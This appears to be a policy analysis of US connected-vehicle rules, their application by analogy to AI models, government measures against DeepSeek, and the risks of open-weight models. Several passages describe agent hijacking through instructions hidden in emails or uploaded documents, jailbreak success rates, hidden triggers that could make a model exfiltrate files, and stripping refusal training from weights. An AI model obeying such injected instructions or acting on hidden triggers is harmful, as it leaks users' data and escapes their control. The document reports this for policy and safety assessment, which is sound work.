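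The rule covers any hardware or software in a connected vehicle that directly enables radio communication above 450 megahertz, which includes mobile networks, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. It excludes sensors, such as radar, and receive-only equipment, such as satellite navigation and AM/FM radio. These exceptions fit BIS's reasons fairly well, because a satellite navigation receiver cannot by itself transmit the car's location.

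The rule also controls the software, but not the hardware, of automated driving systems. It covers only systems that can perform "the entire dynamic driving task" for a sustained period, even if only on certain roads. A feature that keeps the car in its lane while the driver pays attention does not count. The rule applies even if the driving software does not itself communicate with anyone, because someone who reached it through the car's communications link might be able to steer the car.

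### Ownership, control and jurisdiction

The bans apply to technology "designed, developed, manufactured, or supplied" by a person or company under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction. This includes any company with its headquarters in either country. It also includes a company elsewhere if a Chinese or Russian party has the power to decide important matters for it, even if the party doesn't use that power. The power can come from a majority of votes, a dominant minority, board seats or a contract, and the rule sets no fixed percentage for control.

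The US connected-vehicle rules do not treat a supplier's software as Chinese just because of its employees' citizenship, so a Californian supplier's code can be written by a Chinese engineer without becoming Chinese software. The Commerce Department was much stricter with Anthropic in June 2026, when its order covered the company's own foreign employees.

Importers may not bring in connectivity hardware from companies that fail the ownership test, and carmakers may not import or sell connected cars that contain those companies' software. Carmakers under Chinese or Russian control may not run robotaxi services in the United States or sell connected cars there containing any connectivity hardware or covered software. The sales ban applies even if American companies made all the hardware and software. This follows from BIS's reasoning, since the owner of the brand could still collect data and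 send commands through American software.

The rule does not restrict where a car's data go. An American carmaker could send its customers' locations to a server in Shanghai without breaking this particular rule, as long as the car's hardware and software came from acceptable suppliers.

### Firmware, open-source code and older software

Three kinds of software are exempt from the ban. One is firmware whose main purpose is to control a particular piece of hardware, such as the code inside a Bluetooth chip. The separate hardware ban will cover many of the chips themselves a few years later.

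Open-source software is exempt if its "human-readable source code is available in its entirety" for anyone to use, study, modify and redistribute. BIS presumably worries less about code that outsiders can inspect. The exemption ends if someone modifies the code for proprietary purposes and does not share the modified version.

The last exemption covers software components that date from before 17 March 2026, a year after the rule took effect, provided that no company under a foreign adversary's control maintains or alters them afterwards. Suppose that in 2024 a Chinese supplier delivered a program that manages a car's mobile connection. The carmaker can keep using it in 2027 if its own engineers take over maintenance by the cutoff. If the supplier sends a bug fix in summer 2026, the program loses its exemption.

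BIS accepts Chinese code if the author can no longer change it. The D.C. Circuit majority reasoned similarly about the Pentagon's copy of Claude, finding that much of the risk lay in future versions. In both cases, a supplier could still have hidden something in the original. The approach also prevents the people who know the code best from repairing it, so the carmaker needs engineers who can find and fix security holes in somebody else's program.

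### Declarations and authorizations

A carmaker that uses covered software with some foreign involvement must send BIS a declaration of conformity at least 60 days before it first imports or sells each model year. Hardware importers have a similar duty. The company certifies that it has checked its supply chain and that the technology does not come from a Chinese or Russian source. For software, it must have records of the author, date, component and supplier of every proprietary addition. If nothing important changes the next year, the company can send a short confirmation instead. A software update does not by itself require a new declaration.

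BIS can ask for the records but does not have to check them. Its draft rule would have required companies to list in their declarations the outside addresses that a car's connectivity hardware contacts, but the final rule dropped this requirement. An auditor can therefore use the records to find out who wrote a car's software, but would have to test the car to learn what it transmits.

A company that cannot make the declaration can apply for a specific authorization. BIS considers the risk of data theft and remote manipulation, how far the applicant can keep the Chinese or Russian government away from the technology, and whether anyone can verify the applicant's security measures. It aims to decide within 90 days but can take longer, and it does not publish its decisions.

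BIS has also issued three general authorizations, which companies can use without applying. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, one covers cars for display, testing, research, repair or sporting competition, and another covers imports that will be re-exported for sale. The third relies on an Approved Supplier Registry that BIS has not yet published. Once a product and its supplier are listed there together, carmakers can use that product without a declaration. Carmakers under Chinese or Russian control cannot use any general authorization.

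The bans on software and on Chinese- or Russian-controlled carmakers start with model year 2027. The hardware ban starts with model year 2030, or on 1 January 2029 for parts that have no model year.

### Ford, Volvo and Polestar

Ford builds the Lincoln Nautilus SUV in China and sells it in the United States. AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026), a Reuters report, explains that engineers in the United States develop the car's software but workers in China install it. Ford said that installing the software in China was enough to require government approval, presumably because the rule covers companies that supply software as well as those that write it. In June 2026 Ford confirmed that it had applied, and it expected to begin importing the 2027 model in January.

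Volvo Cars needed an authorization for a different reason. The Chinese company Geely owns most of it, so the clause on Chinese-controlled carmakers applies wherever Volvo's software comes from. Volvo announced in May that it had received an authorization, but it still has to meet the rule's requirements for the cars themselves. Geely also owns most of Polestar, which said in June that it was working with the government. The government seems to have refused Polestar an authorization, since Stumpf's *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042* links to an InsideEVs article headlined "Polestar Got A No".

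Because BIS keeps its decisions secret, outsiders cannot tell why two companies with the same majority owner received different decisions. Volvo might have separated its data systems from Geely more thoroughly, or officials might have given weight to its larger American business. Other carmakers would benefit from knowing which safeguards were good enough.

The rule has also changed behaviour outside the United States. The tyre maker Pirelli warned that one of its products could be banned because a large shareholder was Chinese, and the Italian government responded by limiting how many directors that shareholder could appoint. General Motors told some suppliers to remove Chinese parts by 2027. Suppliers have struggled to work out when a product counts as Chinese. Their trade association, MEMA, pointed out that teams around the world write car software together, and asked BIS whether the restrictions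 would apply to "a single line of code".

### The Connected Vehicle Security Act

Congress is considering a stricter version of the rule. The Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026 would put much of the rule into a statute, which a later administration could not withdraw on its own. It would also add Iran and North Korea to the countries covered. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on 22 July, according to Roll Call's *Bill to ban certain Chinese cars approved by Senate panel* (2026).

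The committee's version of the bill replaced the test of control with a percentage threshold. *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban* (Li, 2026) reports that this version could ban a carmaker's connected vehicles if Chinese entities together owned or controlled more than 15 per cent of the company. CongressDocket's *Prohibition on connected vehicles and other transactions* adds that the bill as introduced counted votes and board seats as well as shares. Suppose two unrelated Chinese investors each hold 8 per cent of a German carmaker and neither has a seat on its board. Their holdings would probably not trigger the present rule, because they cannot decide anything important, but their combined 16 per cent could get the carmaker's connected vehicles banned from the American market under a 15 per cent test.

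A fixed percentage is easier to apply than a judgment about control, and companies would know whether the rule covered them. But it is a poor indicator of who can access a car remotely. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee, warned that the bill would have difficulty becoming law unless its sponsors narrowed it, and senators disagreed about whether it would apply to European carmakers.

In early December the sponsors announced an agreement between the two chambers. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026) presents it as a ban on connected vehicles, software and hardware linked to China. The latest House text, as described in EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026), would ban vehicles from a "foreign entity of concern" from January 2027, keep roughly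 the rule's dates for software and hardware, and expire after 15 years unless the Commerce Secretary extended it. Each violation could cost $1.5 million or five times the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The list of banned hardware includes some electronics in electric-car batteries, although BIS had dropped battery management from its own rule.

EconoTimes also describes the House ban as covering "motor vehicles" that companies mainly design or make in one of the four countries. If the final law used those words without requiring that the vehicle be connected, it would ban even a Chinese car with no radio. That part of the law would then apply based on origin, regardless of the vehicle's architecture.

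This would fit the sponsors' other aim of protecting American carmakers from cheaper competition, because a Chinese car with no network connection can still take sales from them even though it cannot spy for Beijing. The first finding in the U.S. Senate's *Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026* (2026) concerns the auto industry's importance to the economy.

Neither chamber had passed the bill by 4 December, according to IANS's *US lawmakers reach deal to ban Chinese-linked vehicles* (2026). It was on the House agenda for the week of 7 December, under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The Senate and the president would then have to approve it, and Stumpf notes that President Trump has invited Chinese carmakers to build cars in the United States.

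A narrower proposal would restrict cars by location. *Connected Vehicles Face Growing National Security Scrutiny Under Defense Bill* (Peters, Fischer and Reinstein, 2026) describes a section of the Senate committee's annual defence bill that would have the Pentagon ban connected vehicles from adversary countries on its property. The ban would apply where a car's camera and radio could do the most damage, and it would not restrict soldiers or anyone else from driving these cars elsewhere.

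### China's standard

China's new standard, GB 47955-2026, covers systems that help with steering and speed while a human remains responsible for driving. The American rule excludes most of these systems because they do not perform the whole driving task. According to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026), 70 per cent of new passenger cars in China have such systems. The ministry announced the standard on 2 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

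Kong (2026), in *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban*, reports that cars with these systems will have to support continuous safety monitoring, data recording and remote management. The requirement applies to newly approved models, so cars already on the road can stay as they are. The official summaries do not mention remote management. Xinhua lists data recording and "vehicle manufacturer safety guarantees". Wang (2026), in the *People's Daily* report *组合驾驶辅助系统安全国家标准发布*, gives a similar list and adds that inspectors will use track tests, road tests and documents. The recording requirement is therefore well supported, but the extent of the manufacturer's remote powers is less certain.

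If a connected car on a motorway fails to detect a stationary lorry and hits it, the manufacturer can learn of the crash the same day, look for similar near-misses in other cars, and restrict the feature until its engineers have fixed it. Without a connection, the manufacturer has to wait for police reports and ask owners to visit a garage. The recording also helps establish whether the driver or the system was at fault, and Xinhua lists "post-event traceability" among the standard's purposes.

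Other Chinese rules govern who can use the records and the link. The unofficial guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) reports that in September China's highest court authorised judges to demand complete driving records from manufacturers and other holders when needed to find the cause of a crash. A Chongqing city law provides for a remote safety officer to take over a vehicle through a cloud platform. According to TechNode, a separate national standard for self-driving cars, which takes effect in July 2027, covers remote assistance.

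The Chinese and US governments agree about what a manufacturer's link to its cars can do. China wants manufacturers to have this link so that they can find and correct faults, and the United States lets American manufacturers have it for much the same reasons. BIS objects when the manufacturer answers to the Chinese government. Drivers in China are in that situation, because the companies that monitor their cars must cooperate with the state. The standard does not cover cars without driver assistance, and buyers can still choose one, but most new cars in China have driver assistance.

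American drivers have a milder version of the same problem. Kong quotes a letter in which more than 100 members of Congress called every vehicle on American roads "a mobile data collection platform". That includes Fords and Teslas, but the rule does not limit the data they collect.

### The US definitions applied to an AI model

The vehicle rule does not cover chatbots, but its definitions can be applied to them by analogy, with the phone, server or laptop in place of the car and a Chinese company's model in place of the driving software. An American user could use the model through an app that connects to the developer's servers, through an American company that hosts the published weights, or by running the weights on their own laptop.

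| Part of the rule | Chinese company's app | Chinese weights on an American company's server | Chinese weights on a laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A radio or network link | Yes, to the developer | Yes, between the host and its customers | Yes, the laptop's own Wi-Fi, though the model does not need it |
| A Chinese developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open-source exemption | No, if the developer keeps its code private | Doubtful | Doubtful |
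| Exemption for older software | No, if the developer keeps changing the model | Possible for weights from before 17 March 2026 | Possible for weights from before 17 March 2026 |
| Who would file a declaration | The app store or another distributor | The host | Nobody, if the user downloaded the weights |

All of BIS's reasons clearly apply to the app, because its developer receives every prompt, can change the model overnight and has to obey Chinese law.

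A Chinese-developed model running on an American company's server is a harder case. A literal reading of the rule would ban the model because a Chinese company developed it, even though the American host, not the developer, can see the prompts and alter the copy on the server. If the rule is meant to keep data and control away from the Chinese government, the host's ownership matters more than the developer's, and the ownership test would be more useful if lawmakers applied it to the host.

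Nearly every laptop has Wi-Fi, so nearly every laptop counts as "connected" under the vehicle rule's definition of a link, whether or not the model ever uses the network. That connection seems irrelevant for a model that only answers questions, because nothing leaves the machine and the developer cannot access it. But if an agent program lets the model run commands on a laptop that is online, the model could send the user's files elsewhere, perhaps because someone trained it to do so when it encounters a particular phrase. The vehicle rule likewise covers driving software because it controls a machine that has a link. Lawmakers who borrowed the rule could reasonably cover models with access to both the user's files and the network, and exempt the others.

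### Are weights open source?

The rule's open-source exemption probably would not cover downloadable models, even though many people call them open source. The exemption requires complete, human-readable source code, and a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read as a programmer reads code. The program that runs the model may well qualify, but it contains little of what the model has learned. Publishing the training data and training code, which many "open" releases leave out, would bring a model closer to meeting the definition.

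A lawyer could also argue that weights are not software, because a computer executes the program that uses them in calculations, not the weights themselves. The ban would then not cover weights, and they would need no exemption. BIS is unlikely to accept this reading, because it would leave a large gap in the vehicle rule. Self-driving systems also rely on neural networks, so a Chinese company could supply the weights used to recognise pedestrians and control braking, as long as an American company wrote the program around them.

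Weights have some of the advantages of open-source code. Anyone can test them, compare copies and retrain them, and the developer cannot change a copy that somebody else holds. But tests can miss a harmful response to a rare prompt, which is the "model poisoning" that the Pentagon's lawyers described. An exemption for weights could therefore depend on what they are connected to. It would be fairly safe for a model that summarises documents on an isolated computer, but much less safe for an agent that manages a company's email.

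Even if the open-source exemption covered weights, a Chinese model would lose it when an American bank fine-tuned the model on the bank's own records, because the bank would have modified the model for proprietary purposes and could hardly share the result. This would be a strange outcome, since the original model would keep the exemption if a bank used it unchanged.

The exemption for older software could fit AI better. A copy of DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, would qualify if weights count as software components and no Chinese company has altered that copy since the deadline. Kimi K3 would not qualify, because Moonshot published it after the deadline, in July 2026. The date makes sense for carmakers, who needed time to replace suppliers, but it doesn't show which model is safer. The other half of the exemption, which depends on whether the original supplier can still change the product,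 is more useful for AI because it separates a downloaded file from a service that its developer updates every week.

China's requirements would divide the same three deployments differently. The app could easily provide monitoring, recording and remote management, and so could a model on an American server if the host took on the manufacturer's duties. Weights on a laptop could do so only if the user ran them inside a program that reported to an outside party. Microsoft does something like this with Paint, but a user who has the weights can choose another program. A Chinese-style rule for AI would either effectively ban independent local use or go unenforced.

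### Why cars are easier to regulate

Each car has an identification number, and an American carmaker's declaration to BIS states which series of numbers it covers. If BIS later finds a forbidden component, it can work out which cars contain it. Copies of a model's weights have no such numbers, and a user can rename, compress or share the file and it will work as well as before.

The rule is enforceable mainly because a Chinese car has to arrive at a port, where customs officers can stop it, and a dealer has to sell it. BIS therefore needs the cooperation of only a modest number of companies, which have a lot to lose. By contrast, a person in Ohio can download model weights from a server in Singapore in an afternoon, with no importer to sign a declaration or seller to fine.

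A model's origin is also harder to trace than a software component's. A carmaker can list its software components and remove a Chinese one, though MEMA argues that the boundaries are sometimes unclear. When an American developer fine-tunes a Chinese model, every weight can change slightly, and nobody can then separate the Chinese contribution from the American one. Distillation makes the origin even harder to trace, because an American developer could train a new model on a Chinese model's answers without using any of its weights.

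The vehicle rule's legal basis might not cover published models either. The emergency statute behind it has an exception for "informational materials", which Legion Legaltech raised against the June order on Anthropic's models. A court might well apply that exception to a freely published model file, though it would be unlikely to apply it to a vehicle.

These difficulties mostly disappear when a company sells a device with the model already installed. A laptop has a serial number, an importer and a retailer, so a declaration about its built-in model would be no harder to administer than one about a car's software. But Ford's experience with the Nautilus suggests that, under such a rule, an American company's model might need a licence if a factory in Shenzhen copied it onto the laptops.

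## DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's downloadable weights

People can already use models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company in Hangzhou, in all three of the ways just compared. DeepSeek's chatbot app sends users' questions to servers in China, and the company also publishes its models' weights for others to host or download. The developer and the model stay the same, so most of the difference in risk comes from the deployment.

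A test of DeepSeek's downloadable weights doesn't establish how DeepSeek's own service will answer. DeepSeek can add filters and instructions to the service that are not in the weights, and it has secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude.

Governments began to restrict DeepSeek in January 2025. Most of the early measures applied to the app, but by 2026 American officials were trying to remove the model itself from government systems, no matter who hosted it.

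### Risks that end when the weights move

If a civil servant pastes a confidential draft budget into DeepSeek's app, the company receives the text and stores it in China, where the authorities have wide powers to demand data from private firms. Markwayne Mullin, the US Secretary of Homeland Security, objected that DeepSeek's hosted models collect personal information and trace users' "digital fingerprints" (Johnson, 2026, *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*).

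If the civil servant uses the same weights through an American cloud company, DeepSeek gets none of this. The cloud company may receive the budget instead, so the ministry still has to choose a host it trusts. If the ministry runs the weights on its own computers, the budget can stay on them.

Moving the weights also ends DeepSeek's control over the model and avoids the app's security flaws. Mullin's department cited research that found "multiple critical vulnerabilities" in the iPhone version, which someone running the weights does not need to install.

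### Risks that travel with the weights

In *DeepSeek Unmasked* (April 2025), the congressional Select Committee on the CCP alleged that DeepSeek's app sends data to China and that the underlying model covertly censors information as Chinese law requires. Running the model on a new host solves the data problem, but any censorship built into the model remains.

The best public evidence on the model comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) compares three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks.

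One set of tests measured agent hijacking. For example, an agent asked to summarise the day's email is hijacked if it obeys an instruction in one of the messages to send the user's password to a stranger. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than agents on leading American models to follow such instructions. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

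This weakness complicates the case for local hosting. If the ministry runs the weights on its own servers, DeepSeek doesn't receive its budget. But if the model works as an agent with access to email, an outsider, with or without ties to China, might still trick it into sending the budget out.

CAISI also found that R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. This matters most to a business that uses the model in a public chatbot, because any customer could try the technique. It matters less for criminals who download the weights, because users who host open weights themselves can get around safeguards "regardless of their robustness", as NIST (2026) warns in its assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2.

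On a set of politically sensitive questions, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025) reports that the censorship persists when people run the weights locally. The slant would be a serious fault in a program that teaches history, but it would rarely affect one that sorts invoices.

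A new host can try to reduce the slant by fine-tuning the model. The Washington think tank CSIS has studied DeepSeek's foreign-policy biases, and its *Hawkish AI?* recommends that national security organisations fine-tune language models with expert help and keep testing them. An app user can do neither to the model on DeepSeek's servers.

Hidden behaviour is harder to assess. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee warned in a joint report on Chinese models that the models' behaviour can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). CAISI's published findings do not include a hidden trigger in DeepSeek's weights, but tests could miss one, as they could in the Pentagon's copy of Claude. A government has more reason to worry about hidden triggers when the developer answers to a rival state.

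### How far to trust the CAISI results

The Commerce Department has an interest in the outcome. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the evaluation with the words "American AI dominates". A modest bias in the choice of tests would be unlikely to explain such large gaps on hijacking and jailbreaking. But "12 times more likely" to be hijacked could mean 12% versus 1% or 60% versus 5%, and the difference would matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to use the model.

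The 2025 figures also may not describe the newer DeepSeek V4. CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026, but NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* covers only capability and cost, not hijacking, jailbreaking or censorship.

To compare capability, CAISI used a method from school testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time. CAISI estimated that V4 was about eight months behind the best American models.

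In 2025 CAISI found an American model that matched DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less. In the 2026 evaluation, DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. A ban on the weights would therefore probably cost American businesses more now than it would have in 2025.

Chinese models are not inherently poor at resisting hijacking. NIST found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, may resist hijacking and jailbreaking better than the other Chinese open models it had evaluated. A rule that banned weights because of hijacking would work better if it set a standard for resistance instead of naming a country.

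CAISI ran V4 on cloud chips under its own control and repeated one of DeepSeek's published tests to check its setup of the model. This work also shows that one organisation can treat the service and the weights differently. According to Johnson, the Commerce Department confirmed in 2025 that it had blocked the use of models like DeepSeek, but the department's testers at CAISI could still study the weights without sending any prompts to China.

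### What the early measures covered

Data protection authorities acted against the service. On 30 January 2025 Italy's authority, the Garante, ordered the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot to stop processing Italian users' data. It had asked the companies what data they collected and where they stored it, and considered their answers completely inadequate. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of the app in February on the advice of the privacy regulator, which found that the company had sent users' data abroad without their consent. The app returned in April, after DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy. In June Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, because DeepSeek had not shown that German users' data was adequately protected in China.

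These three measures fit their stated risk well. All concerned personal data that DeepSeek itself received, and none affected an Italian or Korean company that ran the weights on its own servers. The Korean measure also allowed DeepSeek to return, because a company can correct how it handles data. The Berlin commissioner's approach was weaker in practice, since an app store can remove an app but not the website that offers the same chatbot.

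Governments protecting their own systems often used broader wording. In February 2025 Australia told its departments to remove DeepSeek's products, applications and web services from official systems and devices. "Products" could include downloaded weights, even on a machine that never connects to the internet.

Virginia's governor issued an executive order the same month. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes the order's three prohibitions. State employees may not download or use DeepSeek's AI on government devices, contractors may not do so on equipment the state owns or leases, and nobody may do so over the state's wireless networks. A visitor who opens the app on a state agency's Wi-Fi would break the order, but could run already downloaded weights offline without breaking it. The network rule makes sense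 for the app, because prompts would travel over the state's equipment to China, but it makes less sense for downloading the weights, because the file travels only towards the user.

One early bill in Congress would probably not cover the weights. Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* would ban the DeepSeek application, or any successor application or service that the Chinese fund High Flyer or a company it owns develops or provides. If an American company built its own service on the published weights, High Flyer would not be providing it. A law of December 2025 likewise requires intelligence agencies to remove a "covered application" from their national security systems and those of their contractors, according to AGORA's *Prohibition on Use of DeepSeek on Intelligence Community Systems*.

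| Measure | What it restricts | DeepSeek's own app | Weights on another company's server | Weights on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, January 2025 | Two companies' processing of Italian users' data | Yes | No | No |
| Australia, February 2025 | Products, applications and web services on government systems | Yes | Unclear | Probably, on government machines |
| Virginia, February 2025 | Downloading or using DeepSeek's AI on state devices and networks | Yes | Unclear | Probably, on state devices |
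| South Korea, February to April 2025 | New downloads of the app | Yes | No | No |
| Berlin, June 2025 | The app's place in Apple's and Google's stores | Yes | No | No |
| US intelligence law, December 2025 | A "covered application" on national security systems | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| US Homeland Security order, July 2026 | DeepSeek's products, and other companies' products built on them, in civilian agencies | Yes | Yes | Yes, on agency machines |

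### The Homeland Security order

The last measure in the table, an order that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published in October 2026, goes furthest. It requires civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove any they already have. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations" and was originally dated 24 July. Johnson dates Mullin's letter to 26 June. By either date, the ban had existed for months before the public learned of it.

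DHS acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, a 2018 law that the Pentagon also used against Anthropic. According to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025), a council of officials reviews a supplier and makes a recommendation. DHS then decides for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defence, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. The DeepSeek order therefore doesn't cover national security systems. According to Udinmwen's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (2026), it also doesn't restrict private companies' or individuals' own use.

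If a contractor sells a benefits agency a claims-sorting program that runs DeepSeek's weights on a server in Virginia, the order appears to cover it. But Mullin's reasons mostly concern servers in China, the personal information DeepSeek collects, and flaws in its iPhone app, none of which applies to this program. The only reported reason that does apply is that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Ordinary malware would more likely be in the files or code that come with the weights, and a contractor can inspect or replace those.

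The order also encourages agencies to monitor outgoing traffic and log attempts to extract data until they have removed DeepSeek. This is good advice for an agency whose staff have used the app, but such monitoring would reveal little about a claims program that ranks applicants unfairly without sending data out of the agency.

DHS could have made a better case with CAISI's results. If the claims program reads documents that applicants upload, someone could hide instructions in one of them, and a model that is easily hijacked might approve the claim. This could happen on any server. DHS could also argue that it cannot rule out hidden behaviour and that agencies have other models to choose from. For the government's own systems, these are fairly good reasons for caution, and they support a wide order better than the reasons DHS emphasised, which justify little more than banning the app.

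Read literally, the phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" could cover a product that contains no AI model, if a contractor used DeepSeek to write some of its code. That product would have neither a link to China nor the model's weaknesses. Another contractor might not know that a component it bought contains DeepSeek's weights under a different name.

Agencies can ask for an exception if, for example, removing DeepSeek would stop them from doing an essential task. Bot Mutiny reports that they had 60 days from the order's issuance to apply, but doesn't explain how to count them. Sixty calendar days from 24 July ended on 22 September, four weeks before publication. CAISI is in a civilian department, so it may need an exception to test DeepSeek's next model.

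### American proposals in 2026

The DHS order names only DeepSeek, so an agency could switch to Moonshot's Kimi or Alibaba's Qwen, which have raised similar concerns. John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee, wants to close this gap with his No Adversarial AI Act, which he says would ban all models from foreign adversaries in federal systems (Select Committee on the CCP, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026). By his description, the ban would cover both an app hosted in China and weights on an isolated American server, because it depends on who made the product, like the ownership test for cars.

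Senator Tom Cotton asked Lutnick in July for broader restrictions on government contractors' use of Chinese models, according to Prokerala's *US senator warns against Chinese AI models*. The reported request doesn't distinguish local from hosted use. The difference would matter to a contractor that uses a local Chinese model to translate its own brochures, because that model might never process government data.

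For private companies, officials have considered putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that Americans may not supply with controlled items without a licence. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays a report by Axios, claims that a listing would effectively block American access to the developers' technology. That seems too strong for weights, because the list mainly restricts what Americans send to a company, and a person who downloads a file sends it very little. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) is already on the list but still publishes models that Americans can download. A listing would probably disrupt paid dealings with DeepSeek's hosted service more than local use of its weights, even if nobody designed it to distinguish between the two.

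In June the administration delayed blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to avoid worsening relations with Beijing, according to Newsquawk's *US delays blacklisting China's DeepSeek and over 100 Chinese firms* (2026). Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that by mid-October the administration had still not blacklisted Chinese open-model developers over distillation.

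A milder plan would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that the Treasury and the White House science office have discussed the plan, and that it would apply to companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash. The report mentions no exemption for models that run on a company's own servers. This breadth is reasonable for a disclosure rule, since House investigators found that much American use of Chinese models is hard to track. A useful disclosure would also state where the model runs and what it can access. Otherwise, officials could not distinguish a company that sends customers' addresses to China from one that summarises restaurant reviews on a server in Ohio.

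But disclosure depends on companies knowing what they use and being willing to report it, and some of the most dangerous users will not report it. The House committees describe a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. South Korea had made DeepSeek fix its app's privacy problems a year and a half earlier, but that measure covered Koreans' data on DeepSeek's servers and could not have stopped someone from using the model against Korean banks.

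## Published weights and the open versus closed debate

South Korea could make DeepSeek repair its app because DeepSeek still ran it. A developer gives up that control over a model's weights on the day it publishes them. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026. Three days later it stopped accepting new subscribers because it was short of computing capacity, according to Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot could still choose its customers and change the model then. On 27 July it published the weights, and anyone with enough hardware could run K3 without going through Moonshot.

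### What a developer gives up

From then on, Moonshot could not recall K3 or see how people used their copies. If it found a dangerous flaw, it could publish a corrected version and ask people to switch. By December it had a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, but people could keep using K3.

A downloaded model comes without the filters and account checks that protect a hosted one. The model is still trained to refuse certain requests, but people who hold the weights can undo that training.

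The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) considers these losses permanent. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) warns that publishing a model with dangerous abilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Supporters of open models accept much of this. The companies that signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter led by the chipmaker Nvidia, acknowledge that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

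A published model can also become more dangerous over time. Hardware gets cheaper and people build better tools around old weights, so tests done before release may underestimate what the model can do two years later. The developer of a hosted model can respond to these changes by tightening its filter.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Publishing a weak model does little harm even though publication can't be undone, so much of the debate depends on how good the best open models are. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

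This method is fairly generous to open models. Epoch randomly resampled the benchmark results many times, recalculated the scores each time, and treated an open model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of the resamples. When Epoch instead required a higher score, the gap grew to six months. Epoch gives two other reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to public ones, and closed developers do not always release their best models.

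*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open models took to match closed models' scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

The gap between open and closed models in hacking ability matters more for safety than their average gap. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, with five attempts at each. It also had them attack simulated networks. One was a company network of about 20 machines, where the attack took 32 steps and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On the company network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it. AISI puts less weight on the network result because it has fewer tests of that kind. The simulated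 networks had no defenders, so real attacks would be harder.

CAISI reached similar conclusions. According to NIST, CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 (December 2025).

AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so it concluded that open models were catching up in hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) gives less support to that trend, placing the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's hacking index. The gap may not have widened, because the two organisations use different tests. But AISI had itself cautioned that open models might not quickly repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April.

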